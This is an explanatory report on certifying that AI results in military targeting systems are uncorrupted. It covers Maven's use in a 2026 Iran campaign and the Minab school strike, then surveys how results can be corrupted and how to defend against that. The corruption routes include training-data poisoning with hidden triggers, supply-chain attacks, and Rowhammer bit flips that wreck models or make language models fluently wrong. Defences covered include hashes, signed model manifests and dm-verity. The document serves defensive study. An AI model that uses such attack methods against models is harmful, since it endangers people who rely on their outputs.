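# Certifying that AI outputs in military systems have not been corrupted

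## What an AI result is in a military system, and what certifying it means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce large amounts of sensor data and text to short results, such as a vehicle marked in a drone image or a list of possible targets ranked by importance. People or weapons then act on these results. Certifying such a result means giving its recipient evidence about which model produced it, what data it was produced from, and whether anyone interfered along the way. Computer security has long had ways to protect files and messages, but AI also requires protecting a computation that no person can follow by eye.

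An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) set by training. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output. Data, a model or a result has integrity if nobody has changed it without authority. The United States is the best-documented user of AI in war, but *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) lists Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI for military decisions. It describes corrupting data as a strategy that armed forces may now use against one another.

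### From the sensor to the decision

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the path a result takes. The first is a small reconnaissance drone with a camera and an image detector, a model that finds and labels objects in pictures. Its radio link to the ground is too weak and drops out too often to carry video, so the drone sends only detection messages of a few dozen bytes, each with an object type, a position, a time and a confidence score.

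A drone's camera turns light into a grid of numbers, called a frame. The drone's computer holds the frame in memory and shrinks it to the size the detector needs. Before take-off, technicians loaded the detector's weights from a file that a contractor delivered. During inference, the detector combines the pixel values with these weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. It outputs a label ("truck"), a confidence score (0.91) and a box in the image. Software packs these into a message, the radio transmits it, and a mark appears on a map at the ground station. An operator decides whether to send a second drone, request a strike or do nothing. In some designs, a weapon acts on the detection with no person in between. In both cases, the recipient gets only the message, not the image.

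In the headquarters example, a language model in a military data centre processes several hundred reports a day, summarises them and ranks possible targets. Electricity and bandwidth are plentiful there, so the data centre can run checks that the drone cannot. But the input comes from many sources, the weights are spread across several machines, and the output is fluent prose in which a false sentence looks much like a true one.

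| Stage | Drone example | Headquarters example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | One camera frame | Several hundred reports, from people and from other models |
| Storage | The drone's memory, for a moment | Databases, for days or years |
| Model | A small detector on board | A large language model that a supplier updates |
| Inference | On the drone's own chip | Across several processors |
| Message | A few dozen bytes by radio | A document over an internal network |
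| Screen | A mark on a map | A summary and a ranked list |
| Decision | An operator or a weapon | A commander and staff |

Real systems join the two. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, is the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the installation at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. Human analysts are responsible for validating the labels. The user can then compare the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike from the same screen and monitor its effects.

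Maven added language models later. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, has said they can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and pick out patterns over time. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which Maven's language-model assistants drew on detections from an external AI system. When one model's output becomes another's input in this way, a forged message from a drone could reach headquarters as a single line among hundreds.

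Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wants a "golden thread" of data from sensors to decision and action, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Copying by hand causes mistakes, but it meant that a person handled the data at each transfer.

### The scale of use: Maven in the Iran campaign

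The 2026 war with Iran gives some idea of how many decisions such systems now feed, though the public figures need to be read with care. The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February. At a press briefing on 2 March, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 1,000 targets had been struck in the first 24 hours (transcript: Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). On 8 April he gave the total for 38 days as more than 13,000. *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (Department of War, 2026) describes 4,000 of these targets as "dynamic", meaning that they emerged when aircraft were already in the air. Two days before Caine gave his total, CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) had put it at 13,000 or more.

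These are counts of targets, but some later accounts report them as 13,000 strikes. Targets and strikes are different quantities because one target can require several weapons.

How much of the work Maven did is harder to establish. Caine did not mention Maven in his prepared remarks. He credited months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, so many of the first thousand were probably on a list before the war began. Central Command confirmed in the first week that it was using a range of AI tools to manage data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The official link between Maven and the larger number comes from Stanley, who is quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* as saying that the operation "leveraged" Maven for its strike missions, "13,000 targets in 38 days".

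Kane and Chaudhry (2026) go further in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, writing that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first day. The Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, wrote that Maven with Claude "suggested hundreds of targets", supplied coordinates and ranked them. The safer reading is that Maven supported the whole campaign, and that the number of targets it was the first to propose is not public. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. Accuracy is a separate question from integrity, because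 a system that nobody has tampered with can still be inaccurate.

Even on the cautious reading, the pace limits what people can check. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is about 340 a day, although many teams work in parallel, so each target can get more time than these rates suggest. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, each new target needs identification, a check that the identification is correct, and an attack plan. For a dynamic target, all of that happens with aircraft already flying. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision to shoot and that AI can turn processes of hours or days into seconds. The number of people using Maven rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper (2026), in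 *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Few of them could trace a mark on the screen back to the original frame, and none could do it for every mark. Checking where results come from at this rate is possible only if software does most of it.

### Three meanings of certification

Engineers, officials and cryptographers all use the word "certification", for different things.

To an official, certification usually means approving a system before it is used. In the United States the central document is the authority to operate, which is permission to run a system on the department's networks. Defense One reported that Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that the path from a first call for proposals to this authority "could be 18 months". The approval covers a system in a given configuration, so an operator who receives a detection from a drone cannot tell from the approval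 whether the drone is still running the software that officials examined.

Researchers in machine learning use "certify" for a mathematical guarantee of robustness. A model that gives an image x the label f(x) is certifiably robust at x, within a distance ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε. If ε is two brightness levels out of 255, for instance, changing any or all of the pixels by up to two levels each cannot change the label from "truck" to "bus". The guarantee can hold even if the label is wrong, and it does not establish which model the drone ran. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, a thesis from Emory University, combines the two meanings of "certify" by using cryptographic proofs to certify that a network is robust while keeping its weights secret.

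In the remaining sense, which is the central one here, certifying means attaching evidence to a single result. This evidence, called an output certificate, lets the recipient check stated claims about how the result was produced. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the most ambitious version, in which a user who receives an output could verify that it was computed honestly with a specific model, and that the model came from a specific training method and dataset. Balan, Learney and Wood knew of no system that achieved all of this. Working methods covered separate stages, and the connections between those stages were the weak point.

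Output certificates depend on official approval and robustness guarantees. Evidence that the approved model ran is worth no more than the approval itself, and even a perfectly certified computation is of little use if changing a few pixels in the input could have changed the result.

### The six claims

An output certificate can support some or all of the following claims. In the drone example they read:

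1. The input is authentic. The frame came from this drone's camera, at the stated time and place, and nobody edited it before the detector ran.
2. The model is the approved one. The weights in the drone's memory are those that the officials examined, bit for bit.
3. The computation was correct. Those weights, applied to that frame, really do give "truck, 0.91". A faulty chip or a hidden shortcut in the software would break this claim even with the right weights in place.
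4. The result is unaltered. The message on the operator's screen is the one that the detector produced.
5. The result is fresh. An enemy who recorded yesterday's genuine message and retransmits it today has altered nothing, yet the truck may be long gone.
6. The result is true of the world. There is a truck at that position.

Each of the first five claims can fail while the other four hold, so no single mechanism covers them all. "Verified" on a screen is therefore meaningless unless the operator knows which claims somebody checked.

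A claim that an output is true of the world is different from a claim that it was computed correctly. Let s be the state of the world, x the camera's image of it, w the model's weights and y the output, so that y = f(x, w). A check on the computation tests whether x, w and y satisfy this equation, and it does not use s. If a real missile launcher and a good plywood decoy produce the same image x, the weights, output, signatures and proofs will also be the same, so a check that passes the launcher must also pass the decoy. More computing power or stronger cryptography would not help, because the image does not contain the information needed to tell the two apart. That information has to come from outside the computation, for example from a second sensor of another kind or a person who goes and looks.

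Vendors sometimes confuse correct execution with accuracy. *Verifiable Inference in Artificial Intelligence*, a definition page from the blockchain company Chainlink, describes proofs that a model executed correctly and then states that this "ensures AI outputs are accurate and trustworthy". Such proofs can support a claim of correct execution, but a model can execute correctly and still produce an inaccurate output.

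In the war with Iran, the US struck a false target with no sign of tampering. On 28 February, a US cruise missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a preliminary Central Command assessment, which found that US intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, though it had long since been converted to civilian use. According to Klare, the assessment also said the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and pointed to human error, and Klare considers AI's role unclear.

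The answer to that dispute changes little for certification. As far as anyone has reported, the map record was genuine. If every file and message in the chain had carried a valid signature, the signatures would have authenticated a record of a base that was no longer there. A simple freshness check on the target list would not have caught the error either, because a list made a minute ago can rely on a map that is years old. A certificate that included the date of the last survey might have given a careful officer a reason to stop, but finding the school would still have required the officer or new imagery.

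### Hashes, commitments, signatures, provers and verifiers

The evidence in an output certificate rests on a few cryptographic tools, which are easier to grasp from small examples than from definitions.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit. A technician can therefore detect any change to the weights on a drone by comparing their hash with the one on the approval papers, without inspecting the weights themselves. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but the method is secure because nobody knows how to find such a pair. However, the comparison will not reveal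 a change if someone replaces both the file and the recorded hash.

A commitment is a published value that fixes something in advance without revealing it. Suppose an analyst wants to record a forecast of which of twenty bridges the enemy will cross, but keep it secret until afterwards. The analyst writes down "bridge 14" and a long random number, and publishes the hash of the two together. After the crossing, the analyst reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash. The analyst cannot switch to bridge 9, since that would need another text with the same hash. Cryptographers call this property binding. The random number keeps the forecast hidden, because without it a colleague could hash all twenty names and see which one matched. A supplier can commit to a model's weights in the same way. Balan and colleagues explain that later evidence can refer to the published value, so a customer can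 detect a switch to a cheaper model without having the weights.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In a toy version of the RSA method, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key is the number 7. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the sender computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. If an enemy alters the message so that its hash becomes 5, the remainder is still 4 and the check fails. Anyone can work out the secret key here, because 33 is 3 × 11. Real keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, far beyond what anyone has factored. The usual standard, as Balan and colleagues put it, is that an attacker who has collected many signed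 messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. A valid signature identifies the key but not the person or machine that used it.

The prover is whoever produces evidence about a computation, and the verifier is whoever checks it. For example, someone who divides 8,051 by each prime in order needs 23 divisions to find that it is not prime. A prover who already knows the factors can hand over 83 and 97, and the verifier needs only one multiplication to confirm it. Such a scheme is useful if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement and a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one. In this example the verifier also learns the two factors. A zero-knowledge proof would reveal only that the statement is true, which is attractive when the secret is a classified model.

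For AI, the statement to prove is that a given output came from a committed model and a given input, and the evidence is called a proof of inference. Checking the proof can take little work, as it did with 8,051, but producing it can take many times the work of the inference itself. In the drone example, the prover is a small computer running on a battery.

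## Where a result can be corrupted

Before choosing checks for a system, its designers need to know where a result could be corrupted and who could reach each of those places. Four kinds of attacker cover most cases: a supplier of models, software or chips; an insider with legitimate access; an intruder who has broken into the network; and a captor who holds the device, such as a drone that came down behind enemy lines. The table lists the places in order, from the model's training to the operator's screen. Any attack may give the operator a false result, so "true of the world" appears only where that claim can fail while the other five hold.

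| Entry point | Who could reach it | Claim that fails | How it would look to an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplier, insider, or anyone whose web pages the supplier collects | True of the world | Normal results, except on certain objects or when a hidden trigger appears |
| Stored intelligence | Insider, network intruder | Authentic input if someone edits a record; true of the world if the record is merely old | A confident summary based on a wrong record |
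| Sensor input | An enemy in front of the camera; a captor or insider with access to its wiring | True of the world for a decoy; authentic input for substituted frames | An ordinary detection, or an empty field |
| Weights | Supplier, insider, intruder, captor, or another program on the same chip | Approved model | Anything from nonsense to errors on a few chosen inputs |
| Software and drivers | Supplier, insider, intruder | Correct computation, and possibly any of the first five | Often nothing unusual |
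| Processor | Chip maker, captor; also plain defects | Correct computation | Rare errors that vanish when another chip repeats the work |
| Network | Intruder, or an enemy with a radio | Unaltered result, fresh result | False, missing or repeated marks on the map |
| Display | Insider or intruder at the ground station | Unaltered result | A mark that differs from the logged message |

The weak points differ between the two example systems. A captor can take the drone apart and copy its weights and perhaps its secret signing key, which would let the captor send messages that appear to come from the drone. The headquarters has guards and locked server rooms, but an intruder can corrupt its language model's output without access to the model by editing one of the reports the model reads.

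Software is the hardest row of the table to cover because there is so much of it. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) counted the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that together could make up an AI system, and found 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. A drone's detector would need only a fraction of this, but its builders would still have written very little of the code it runs.

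Attackers have already used this route against civilian systems. In February 2024 researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. Early in 2026 attackers published a doctored release of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. The release stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus do not say that either incident falsified a model's results, though code with that much access could have done so. They also point out that AI systems tend to degrade silently instead of crashing, while the usual monitoring tools measure delays and error rates. Such tools would not raise an alarm if a detector began to miss one truck in five.

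### What a single changed bit can do

Even if technicians load the right weights before take-off, the weights may change later in the computer's memory. Memory chips hold each bit as an electric charge. In some chips, a program that accesses certain rows of memory very rapidly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows until bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to write.

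In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI inference. They attacked five well-known image classifiers running on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. These classifiers sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so pure guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy before | After one flip in the highest exponent bit | After one flip in the lowest digit bit |
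|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |
| Average | 71.26% | 0.08% | 71.24% |

The difference between the last two columns comes from how computers store numbers. These models stored each weight in 16 bits, using a form of scientific notation in which some bits hold the digits and others, called the exponent, hold the scale. If the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.05 changes from 0 to 1, the weight grows by a factor of 65,536, to about 3,277, and dominates the sums in the layers that follow. A change in the lowest digit bit alters a weight by at most a tenth of a percent. Lin and colleagues tried four flips. The two that hit the highest exponent bit ruined every model, while the two that hit digit bits had almost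 no effect.

The result depended on conditions that favoured the attacker. The accuracies are the worst from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, although for one of the two harmful flips eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of accuracy on average. The attacker's program shared the GPU with the victim's model, and the card's error correction was off. A long search of four memory banks found only eight flips, and the same tests produced none on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080. The experiment is closer to a data centre that shares GPUs between users than to a drone whose chip runs only its own detector, where an attacker would first have to get a program on board.

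*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that error correction, which looked adequate in 2025, does not reliably protect a GPU's memory from bit-flip attacks. The card stores extra bits with each small block of data, which let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommends error correction, which slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. With it off, the *GPUThor* attack caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, against 16 in the earlier work. With it on, the attack still caused about one error an hour that the card could detect but not repair, and each of these made the GPU unusable until a reset. When three bits flipped in the same block, the card could "repair" the data to a wrong value and raise no alarm. The team used such errors to gain administrator rights on the machine. An attacker with those rights can usually change a model's weights,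 results and logs without having to aim bit flips at the weights.

Language models have many more weights than these classifiers, but they are vulnerable too. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) flipped one bit out of billions in models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families and pushed their accuracy on two standard tests below the level of guessing. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for unusually large values would have missed it.

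Most bits do not matter this much. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) simulated flips in software. They used five published methods for finding vulnerable bits and tested 64 candidates from each. On Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, flipping any one of the 64 bits from one method cut accuracy by at least a tenth, while none of the 64 from another did. On Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B, only five of the 320 candidates did.

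They then flipped the same 64 Llama bits, without searching for new ones, in models for images and text that other developers had built on Llama. Accuracy at least halved every time. This matters to an armed force that adapts a published model, because the enemy can download the original and take its time finding the weak bits.

Some of this damage would be obvious on a screen. Many of the damaged models in Wang and colleagues' experiments gave the same output to most questions, often a blank or a line break. Other bit flips were harder to notice. At least 14 of the candidate bits in Llama-2-7B, when flipped, made the model give one answer, usually "A", to more than half of a set of multiple-choice questions, yet accuracy fell by less than a tenth. Someone who monitored only accuracy could have missed the change, but counting how often the model gave each answer would have revealed it.

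A careful attacker would avoid both signs. *ObfusBFA* (2025) distinguishes attacks that wreck a model's accuracy from targeted ones, which change the output only for chosen inputs, such as one class of object. A detector under a targeted attack could still find trucks but miss one type of launcher. *TFL* (2026) describes an earlier attack on language models, SilentStriker, that makes the text wrong but leaves it fluent. That would be the worst case in the headquarters example, because a tired reader judges text by its fluency.

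These targeted attacks require flipping specific bits, but physical methods are imprecise. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Rowhammer does not give an attacker full control over how many bits flip or where. Simulations that let the attacker pick any bit therefore measure how fragile a model is, and are weaker evidence of how easily an enemy could exploit that fragility.

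### Errors without an attacker

Processors also make mistakes on their own. Hochschild and colleagues at Google, in *Cores that don't count* (2021), reported a few faulty processor cores for every several thousand machines. These cores gave wrong answers to certain calculations without crashing, and otherwise worked normally. Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), traced a case of missing files to one core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Software that used the result as a file size treated the files as empty and skipped them.

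AI hardware has the same problem. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,000 GPUs, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That count includes only the cases that engineers noticed. A faulty chip in the drone could run exactly the approved weights on a genuine frame, compute a confidence score of 0.12 instead of the correct 0.91, and sign the message with a valid key.

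Radiation can also corrupt a result. High-energy particles from space, which are more numerous at altitude, can flip a bit when they strike a chip. In November 2025 Airbus called for urgent changes to thousands of A320-family aircraft after one of them pitched downwards without a command from its pilots. The company said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Equipment makers protect against this with error correction, shielding or duplicate computers, but all three add weight, cost or power consumption, which are tightly limited on a small drone.

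*Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials in which researchers randomly flipped 3 of every 10,000 bits in most of the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. In 26 trials (5.2%), the model's ability to predict text collapsed. In most of the others, it stayed close to normal. The researchers could reproduce some of the collapses by flipping just one of the bits involved. Each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits at once, which is harsher than what happens naturally, but the results suggest that accidental damage would usually do no harm and would very occasionally break a model.

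The recipient of a wrong result often cannot tell whether an accident or an attack caused it. The cause makes little difference to the certificate, because a check that catches a wrong computation does so either way, but it does affect how people respond. They would replace a defective chip, whereas they would have to investigate an attack and perhaps stop trusting all other drones of the same type.

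### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the clearest real case of a state feeding false machine data to an enemy's operators, although it did not involve AI. It targeted the industrial controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, published his analysis of its code as *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013).

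The older part of the program, as Langner describes it, interfered with the valves that protect centrifuges from excess pressure. It first recorded the plant's sensor readings for 21 seconds, then played the recording in a loop during the attack, so the operators' screens showed a plant running normally. The legitimate control program also kept running, with the recording as its input. An AI model in its place would have done no better. The replayed readings were genuine and unedited, but they were falsely presented as current.

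The damage Stuxnet did is less certain than popular accounts suggest. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. The estimate rests on inspectors' records of machines that Iran removed, but centrifuges of that type also broke down for ordinary reasons. The timing of the losses best fits a later part of Stuxnet, which changed the rotors' speed, so they are not evidence of what the 21-second recording achieved. Press reports have long attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

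### The Minab school strike

The strike on the school in Minab, by contrast, involved outdated data and no known tampering. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports that at least 175 people died, most of them children. Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN, put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

Outside investigators established much of what happened from imagery. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images and verified videos to show that a precision strike had hit the school at around the same time as attacks on the naval base next to it. One video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base. On 11 March, the newspaper reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible.

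Officers at Central Command generated the strike coordinates from an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency record, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed more than a dozen people, also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded from the reported findings that US forces had not taken all feasible precautions.

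Later reporting suggests that people overrode an existing check. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to reverify outdated intelligence, and that senior officers had bypassed them for "expediency". If that is right, the platform had flagged the relevant problem before the strike. The sources are anonymous, and the official findings were still unpublished in early July, when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack. In a letter of 13 July, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) demanded that the Pentagon give Congress the complete, unredacted investigation. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the inquiry, but Press TV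 belongs to the Iranian state, a party to the war, so its account needs independent confirmation.

Outdated data and tampering require different tests. Software could find an edited record in a fraction of a second by comparing it with an earlier signed copy, but detecting an outdated record takes recent imagery and someone with the time and authority to act on it. The pace of the Iran campaign leaves little time for this. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

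### Is military data already a target?

An enemy with access to the same database could have caused the Minab error on purpose, and the officers' screens would have looked the same. Bresnick and Probasco are concerned with this kind of danger. They note that AI decision tools now guide work from logistics to cyber operations, and that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. Because these tools rely on large amounts of data, they argue, an enemy can attack an armed force by corrupting the data its tools use. They add that this could also harm civilian users of data.

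An attacker can poison a model by planting false material where developers will collect it and, in their ordinary work, bring it into the model. INSS, an Israeli security research institute, explains that this requires neither access to a protected system, as hacking usually does, nor an audience, as propaganda does. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, treats poisoning as a method that the United States might use covertly and must expect others to use in return.

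There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an adversary falsifying the output of a military AI system in combat. Warnings of the danger draw on other evidence. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists deliberate corruption among failures that researchers have observed "in experimental settings". An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) cites civilian findings of hostile content in the training data of widely used models, and considers it unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. Small Wars Journal argues by analogy from Sandworm, the Russian hacking group that attacked Ukraine's power grid, and calls Chinese military research into such attacks plausible. Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* finds no solid historical precedent for data poisoning in international law.

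The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nothing has happened. A victim may never notice, as INSS points out, and neither side would have much reason to announce it. But the lack of a case is not evidence for the threat either, and an enemy might prefer other means. Someone who poisons training data has to guess which model will learn from it and cannot easily tell whether the attack worked. Jamming a radio or building a plywood launcher is cheaper, and the results are visible the same day. Ukraine put out wooden replicas of rocket launchers in 2022, and Russia fired cruise missiles at some of them.

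The evidence is stronger for some entry points than for others. Decoys and replayed readings have deceived real adversaries. Bit flips have ruined models on real hardware, but only in laboratories and under favourable conditions. The public evidence on the poisoning of military models still consists of experiments, civilian incidents and analogy. Stale intelligence, which can corrupt a result without enemy action, is the reported cause of the deaths at Minab.

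## Signing the data, the model and the result

Digital signatures are the least computationally demanding protection against tampering with files and messages, because even a small processor can make and check them in a fraction of a second. To protect an AI result, the sensor first signs its data at capture. The officials who approve the model then sign its weights and software, and the device checks those signatures when it loads the files. After each inference, the device signs a record that links the output to the input, weights and code that produced it.

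### Signing data at the source

In the drone example, the camera needs a signing chip with its own secret key. The chip hashes each frame as it leaves the image sensor, then signs the hash together with the time and the camera's number. Before the detector runs, the drone's computer hashes the frame again and checks it against the signature. The check will fail if anyone edited the frame in memory. At 30 frames a second, a small chip may be too slow to sign every frame. It could instead hash every frame and sign a list of 30 hashes once a second, but the detector may have to wait up to a second for the signature.

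Signing protects data only from the chip that computes the hash onward. If that chip is separate from the sensor, an insider or captor can cut the wires between them and feed in recorded frames, which the chip will sign. The chip will also sign a genuine picture of a decoy, such as a plywood launcher.

In the headquarters example, the data are stored reports. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends hashes to detect changes to data in storage or in transit. For training data, it recommends quantum-resistant signatures, with each revision signed by the person who made it. It also recommends a signed log of where data came from and how it changed, that users can add to but not delete from. With such a log, an intruder who edits a report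 leaves either a report without a valid signature or a log entry signed with somebody's key.

The guidance also covers content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a file that record its origin and edits. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, the industry group behind the format, describes how one credential can cover a whole collection of images or a stream of data. The NSA guidance points out that credentials do not by themselves show that the content is true.

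### Signing the approved model

A model usually consists of several files: the weights, the settings and, for a language model, a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. If a supplier signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with old settings, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends signing a single manifest, a list of all the files with their hashes.

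Before loading the model, the device checks whose key signed the manifest and whether its own rules allow that signer. It then checks the signature, hashes the files on its disk and compares each hash with the manifest. If any hash differs, the device rejects the model. The Coalition for Secure AI advises running these checks immediately before loading, because a file can change after delivery. It also advises developers to sign the model as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter the weights before publication.

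*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such manifests. The signature is a separate file, so it works with any type of model. An organisation can use its own keys and certificates, which would suit a military network with no internet connection. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A customer who checks the supplier's signature does not have to trust the website or memory stick that delivered the files.

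A supplier's signature shows who released a model, not that an armed force approved it. The officials who tested the model should add their own signature to the manifest, and the drone should load only files that have it. This signature must cover the exact version on the drone. Engineers often shrink a model to fit a small chip, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This changes the model's hash, so the smaller version needs its own tests and signature.

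Old versions are another problem, because a model still has a valid signature after officials withdraw it. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* recommends a registry of the specific versions that an organisation has tested and approved. A drone that cannot consult a registry in flight could store the lowest version number it is allowed to load.

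### Checking stored weights with a hash tree

A single check at loading misses any change made to the disk between the check and when the program reads the weights. The Linux component dm-verity detects such changes by checking each piece of data whenever a program reads it from storage. Android phones have used it since 2013 to detect changes to their system software.

It relies on a hash tree. Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* gives an example with 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes, or about 134 megabytes, a plausible size for a drone's detector. The software builds the tree from the bottom:

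1. It hashes each block of data, which gives 32,768 hashes of 32 bytes.
2. It packs these hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, which makes 256 blocks.
3. It hashes those 256 blocks and packs the results into two blocks.
4. It hashes those two blocks and puts the results in one top block. The hash of the top block is the root hash.

When the detector reads a block, Linux hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. It then checks the block that holds the stored hash in the same way, and continues up the tree to the root hash. That takes four hashes, whereas checking the whole file would take thousands. An attacker who changes a weight would have to change every hash above it, including the root hash. Nothing in the tree protects the root hash, so officials must sign it or store it where an attacker cannot change it.

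The tree in this example adds 259 blocks, or 0.8%, to the storage. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers on secure hardware, measured the same overhead on its own models. Loading a model from a fast drive took about 80% longer with the checks, but inference then ran at full speed because the weights were already in the GPU's memory.

For the same reason, dm-verity cannot detect a Rowhammer attack that flips bits in the GPU's memory. The drone could catch some of these attacks by periodically hashing the copy in memory. The Linux kernel documentation describes a mode that uses less computation by checking each block only on the first read, but this misses changes made while the system is running. With another option, Linux can rebuild a damaged block from spare data and check the repair against the block's hash. That would help a drone that has to keep flying after accidental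 damage to its storage.

### Why a model's hash does not show how it was trained

With ordinary software, a customer can sometimes check a supplier's account of how a program was made by compiling the published source code and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the supplier's file. If the hashes differ, something in the supplier's process was different from the customer's.

Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this fails for trained models. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. During training, many processors add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the differences grow over millions of steps. Two untampered runs on the same data therefore end with different weights and different hashes.

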